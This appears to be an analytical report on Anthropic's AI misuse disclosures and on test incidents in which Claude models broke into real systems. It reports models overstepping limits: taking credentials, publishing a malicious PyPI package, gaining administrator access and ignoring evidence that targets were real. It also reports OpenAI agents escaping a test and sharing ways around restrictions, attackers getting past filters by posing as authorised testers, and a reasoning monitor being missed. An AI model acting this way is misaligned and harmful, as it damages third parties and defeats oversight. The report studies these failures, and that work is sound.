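In March 2025, Anthropic responded to misuse mostly by banning accounts. After the August and November cases, it also worked on new filters to catch attackers sooner, but an attacker could still break into several networks before being banned, as GTG-1002 had done.

By June 2026, Anthropic was also trying to stop harmful work as it happened. Guru and colleagues describe safeguards on its most capable models that block individual requests, such as those to develop ransomware or copy out data in bulk. They were developing signals to detect patterns not covered by the ATT&CK catalogue, such as long chains of actions without human input.

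Some requests are harder to judge because attackers and defenders both make them. Anthropic now routes the riskier ones through a Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals continue such work. Users can no longer rely on simply claiming to be security testers, as both GTG-2002 and GTG-1002 did. The program may work less well against stolen keys, because a thief with a verified customer's key might also get that customer's permissions unless Anthropic checks more than the account.

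Guru and colleagues do not name the models that have real-time blocking, so it is unclear whether blocking was active on the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models that attackers misused until August 2026. Either it failed to stop some of those attackers, or Anthropic had put its strongest protection on models that the attackers in its reports were not using. It makes sense to protect the most capable models first, because attackers could do the most damage with them, but attackers can also do a lot with the others.

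Anthropic has also limited who gets its strongest models. Through Project Glasswing, it studies the hacking abilities of its most capable model before making it widely available. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company was pausing the general release of new frontier (most advanced) models until its misuse filters improve. He wrote that Anthropic had found the filters "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Eadicicco (2026) also reported the pause in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

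Anthropic's pause on releases and its six-week delay in training its next model are separate decisions, though CyberScoop treated the pause as part of the delay. The pause has no fixed length and ends when the filters are good enough. Anthropic has not published the standard the filters have to meet, so outsiders cannot check when they have met it.

The pause is a stronger measure than any Anthropic took after its 2025 reports, and it reduces the company's sales. But it covers only new models, so it doesn't affect the ones attackers were already using. A criminal with a stolen key can still send requests to Opus and only has to get past Anthropic's filters.

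## How commentators judged the reports, and what Risky Business meant by "again"

The day after Anthropic published its misuse report of 10 September 2026, Risky Business, an Australian company that produces cybersecurity podcasts and newsletters, published *Anthropic agents went hacking again* (Cimpanu, 2026). The piece led with a separate disclosure that Anthropic had made on 9 September, though its headline seemed to be about the misuse report. Anthropic had disclosed that a Claude model broke into an outsider's real computer system during a security test in January. It was the fourth such incident in Anthropic's own tests, and no criminal had directed any of them.

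### Four tests that reached real systems

Anthropic began looking for such incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic published the first results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, six had led to break-ins, at three organisations in total.

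All the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of information. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access. But the connection was open, because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had misunderstood each other.

Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI removed it. One was a security company's malware scanner, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application,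 then stopped when it identified the company as real. The two victims Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

The January incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise, but a fault in the test software kept it running. It tried to give up seven more times. Eventually it found an outsider's machine, used a password stored there to become an administrator, and read one person's private information. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* adds that the model treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise in 87 percent of its reasoning, and raised the possibility that they belonged to someone unconnected with it in only 1 percent.

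Anthropic had missed this incident in its first search and found it in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. METR agreed to investigate all four, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks.

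Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July, it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (whether models act as their developers intend). It argued that Claude had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. In September, it blamed biased reasoning, because Claude tended to disregard evidence that the internet was real, and recklessness, because Claude was willing to cause harm to finish a task. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

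In July, Anthropic was optimistic partly because the research model had stopped attacking on its own. But when the company later reran the model from earlier points in the test, the model usually kept attacking, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

### What "again" referred to

Commentators had been describing a pattern since July. On the day of Anthropic's first disclosure, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote "It happened again!" in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, a blog entry named after Anthropic's post. He was counting OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face as the first occurrence. Six weeks later, Cimpanu used "again" to mean that Anthropic had added a fourth incident to its own three.

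Two Risky Business headlines from early August have the same tone. *Oops! Claude's accidental hacking spree* was a weekly show whose hosts found the accidents "pretty funny". *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* was a more worried bulletin, which argued that AI companies lacked the tools to watch their own models.

That bulletin covered two more cases. A Meta model had broken into a company's systems from a test environment that Irregular had also built. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given several models internet access and found 19 malicious actions against outsiders. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and an OpenAI model took two. Anthropic does not count the British test among its four incidents.

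Cimpanu wrote that Anthropic's agents had "escaped" their test environments, which is misleading because Claude used a connection that people had left open by mistake. OpenAI's models got out of theirs by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw.

### Different failures and different remedies

In the misuse cases, somebody used Claude to try to rob, expose or spy on a victim. In the tests, evaluators were measuring how well Claude could hack invented targets, and they did not intend to harm anyone real. The tests also ran without the filters that Anthropic puts on its released models, because they were meant to measure what a model can do without them. They are therefore poor evidence of how well the filters stop criminals.

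The test environment's isolation failed first, and then the model's judgement failed. Anthropic can fix the isolation by checking every route to the internet, telling the model which systems it may attack and monitoring the tests as they run. These measures would not have hindered GTG-20006, the Russian-linked espionage group, because its operators wanted Claude to reach real networks. Banning the account, the usual remedy for misuse, would not help with the test failures, because the account is Anthropic's own.

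In both series of incidents, Claude acted on a false description of its situation. The extortionist GTG-2002 and the Chinese spies of 2025 told it that they were authorised security testers, and Anthropic's evaluators mistakenly told it that it had no internet access. When Anthropic added clues to the test that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. Training Claude to check whether it has permission could therefore reduce both problems, though it would probably help less against criminals, who can also forge evidence of permission.

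None of the hacking cases in the misuse report involved a Mythos model, although Mythos 5 is capable of hacking. It had already broken into a real security company's systems during a test.

### Risky Business on the misuse reports

Risky Business took Anthropic's 2025 misuse reports seriously, although its view of the August report is harder to find than its view of the November one. Shortly after the August report came out, Computer Newsletter Attack (2025), the newsletter of a security researcher known as The Grugq, announced a coming episode of the podcast *Between Two Nerds*, apparently about Anthropic's report. The Grugq presents the podcast with Tom Uren, who writes on policy and intelligence for Risky Business. The notes for a weekly Risky Business show in September 2025, *On the Salesloft Drift breach and "OAuth soup"*, linked to an episode called "How threat actors are using AI to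 run wild". The show listed the theft of customer data through Salesloft among its main topics, but not Anthropic's report.

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) was more direct about the August extortion case in *Generative AI as a Cybercrime Assistant*, calling it "scary" and a significant improvement on what was possible even a few years earlier. The comparison is modest because it covers how far the technology had come, not how much harm a criminal could do without it.

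In November 2025, Risky Business titled a weekly show *Anthropic's AI APT report is a big deal*. APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", a skilled hacking group that usually works for a state. The hosts were aware of the objections to the report, since the show's notes linked to the Ars Technica and CyberScoop articles that questioned how autonomous the attack had been.

Within a week of CyberScoop and others airing those doubts, Uren (2025) answered them in *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China*. The amount of scepticism surprised him. He thought the campaign looked less like a regular intelligence operation than a research project on how to use AI for espionage, and that researchers testing a new framework would naturally use free, familiar tools. This explains the choice of tools well, but it is a guess about the group's purpose, and it does not answer the critics who wanted to know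 how often Claude had failed.

Uren also expected China and North Korea to adopt the method first. He reasoned that an AI that sometimes makes mistakes suits attackers with many possible victims, such as ransomware criminals and states that steal commercial secrets, because they can move on when it spoils one break-in. Spies who need one particular, well-guarded target lose more from a mistake, so he expected Western agencies to use AI mainly as an aid.

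The September 2026 cases fit his reasoning fairly well. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, who took whatever they could reach with stolen credentials, delegated much of their work to AI. GTG-20006's operators chose each of their Ukrainian and defence targets and directed the break-ins. The prediction about countries was less accurate, since none of the 2026 hacking cases involves North Korea.

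Coverage of the September report is harder to trace. Cimpanu's bulletin was on a break until 21 September. Risky Business published summaries of the three weekly shows that followed the report, and none mentions it. Each summary ends with "much, much more", so the hosts may have discussed it anyway. The AI stories they list are mostly about models misbehaving without a criminal directing them, such as OpenAI agents posting on wikis and Google's Gemini having "finally" committed some crimes.

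One possible reason is that criminals' use of AI was no longer surprising by then. Part of the report was also already familiar to the show's audience. The notes for the August show about Claude's accidents had linked to Microsoft's account of the hotel Wi-Fi attacks, which Anthropic later attributed to GTG-20006.

### Applause, a warning and some doubts

Martin said security experts "largely applauded" the September report, but he criticised its lack of overall figures on misuse. He compared it favourably with similar reports from OpenAI because it analysed several campaigns in depth and included indicators that security teams could use. The lack of such indicators had been the main complaint in the dispute over the November 2025 report, so publishing them probably explains some of the warmer reception. However, Martin named only one of the experts, so it is hard to judge how widespread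 the approval was.

That expert was David Agranovich, who founded Meta's team for disrupting such threats and now works on security at Google. He expected some journalists to report that criminals had used Claude without mentioning that the public knew this only because Anthropic had investigated. He wrote, "If we don't incentivize (or require) companies to share this stuff, they'll stop."

Some headlines match his expectation. One in The Hacker News began "Claude Used to Automate Exploitation", while Martin's own headline credited Anthropic with catching the spies. Agranovich is also largely right about how the public learned of these cases. ReliaQuest and Microsoft exposed the hotel attacks before Anthropic did, but neither named Claude.

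His warning about incentives is plausible, although Anthropic had by then published four misuse reports despite unfriendly coverage of the third. Publishing benefits a company by showing customers and governments that it investigates abuse. But the risks may be growing. The notes for the August show linked to a Wired article whose headline said that nobody knew whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's accidental hacking was illegal, and a later summary reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had ruled out a liability waiver for the leading AI companies. A legal duty to report would reduce the advantage of staying silent, which is presumably why Agranovich mentioned requirements as well as incentives.

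The test incidents show how one company's disclosure can help others. Anthropic searched its own records because OpenAI had disclosed its break-in, and then urged other companies to do the same. If OpenAI had kept quiet, three victims might never have learned that Claude had been in their systems.

Some commentators were skeptical, although their published remarks concern AI companies' warnings in general. HD Moore, who created the hacking toolkit Metasploit, discussed "frontier lab fearmongering" on a podcast that his company sponsored. According to Risky Business's summary, the mood reminded him of the panic when he released Metasploit in 2003. The comparison is a useful caution about predictions of how AI will affect security, but a weaker objection to case studies of break-ins that have already happened.

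Risky Business reported in August that Talos, Cisco's research group, had seen attackers use AI more but found that the effect on victims typically varied with the attacker's skill. Anthropic, as quoted by CyberScoop, wrote that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation. These claims can both be true if investigators can no longer tell a spy from a hacktivist by the quality of the work, but skilled attackers still do more damage with the same AI.

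### Failing safeguards or working detection

The long series of disclosures could mean that Anthropic's safeguards keep failing or that its detection keeps working. Both happened in most of the misuse cases, since Claude did harmful work for attackers whom Anthropic later found. Anthropic (2025) called its safety measures "generally effective" in August 2025 and repeated the sentence word for word in November. Neither report included the number of attempts the measures had stopped, which readers would need to check the claim.

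The number of published cases cannot settle the question. Suppose 100 attackers use Claude in one year and Anthropic catches 20 of them, then catches 40 the next year. Anthropic could publish the same 40 cases whether there were still 100 attackers or 200. If there were 100, the share it caught doubled and 60 went undetected, down from 80. If there were 200, the share did not change and 160 went undetected.

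The time an attacker has before Anthropic steps in is more informative. Anthropic detected the Chinese spies of 2025 within two weeks of the first offensive activity it could confirm. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks, the hacktivist's campaign lasted a month, and the campaign against Vietnam lasted nine months. These periods are measured differently and show no clear trend, but several were long enough for attackers to do serious damage. They better support the view that Anthropic eventually finds persistent attackers than the view that it stops them early.

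Cases that outsiders found before Anthropic did would be evidence of gaps in its detection. The clearest example in the misuse reports is the North Korean job fraudsters in August 2025, because public reporting and tips from partners led Anthropic to many of their accounts. The hotel attacks are a weaker example, because Anthropic was already helping Microsoft investigate them in July.

Outsiders have also found unsanctioned activity by another company's agents. Muncaster reports that a group called Nightingale Collective found about 18,000 posts on a little-known German wiki, where agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had shared answers and ways around their restrictions. OpenAI confirmed the incident. No criminal was involved, and the discovery does not show whether OpenAI had already noticed. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs concluded that companies need ways to detect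 such coordination before they can have rules for reporting it.

Outsiders are less likely to discover that a criminal used Claude. A victim may find the intruder's files and stolen passwords, but the conversation with Claude is in Anthropic's records. One of the Risky Business summaries describes a puzzling hacking campaign in May against RubyGems, a registry for software written in the Ruby language. People learned months later that OpenAI agents had carried it out. The small number of misuse cases that outsiders found first is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic catches most misuse.

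Anthropic's own tests are better evidence of what a search can miss. The company had the complete transcripts but took about seven months to find the January break-in, which its first deliberate search missed. It monitors customers' traffic more closely than it monitored those tests, so the delay doesn't show how long criminals go unnoticed.

The misuse report also casts doubt on Anthropic's July statement that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what Claude did in the tests. The report described attackers who had used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus to break into real networks, so those safeguards did not block all work of that kind. In September, the day before the report was published, Anthropic made the narrower claim that Fable 5's filters would have blocked the three main incidents, which is easier to accept.

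Anthropic also tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event. It would have caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Criminals who convince Claude that they are authorised testers might mislead such a monitor in the same way, since Claude's reasoning would repeat their cover story.
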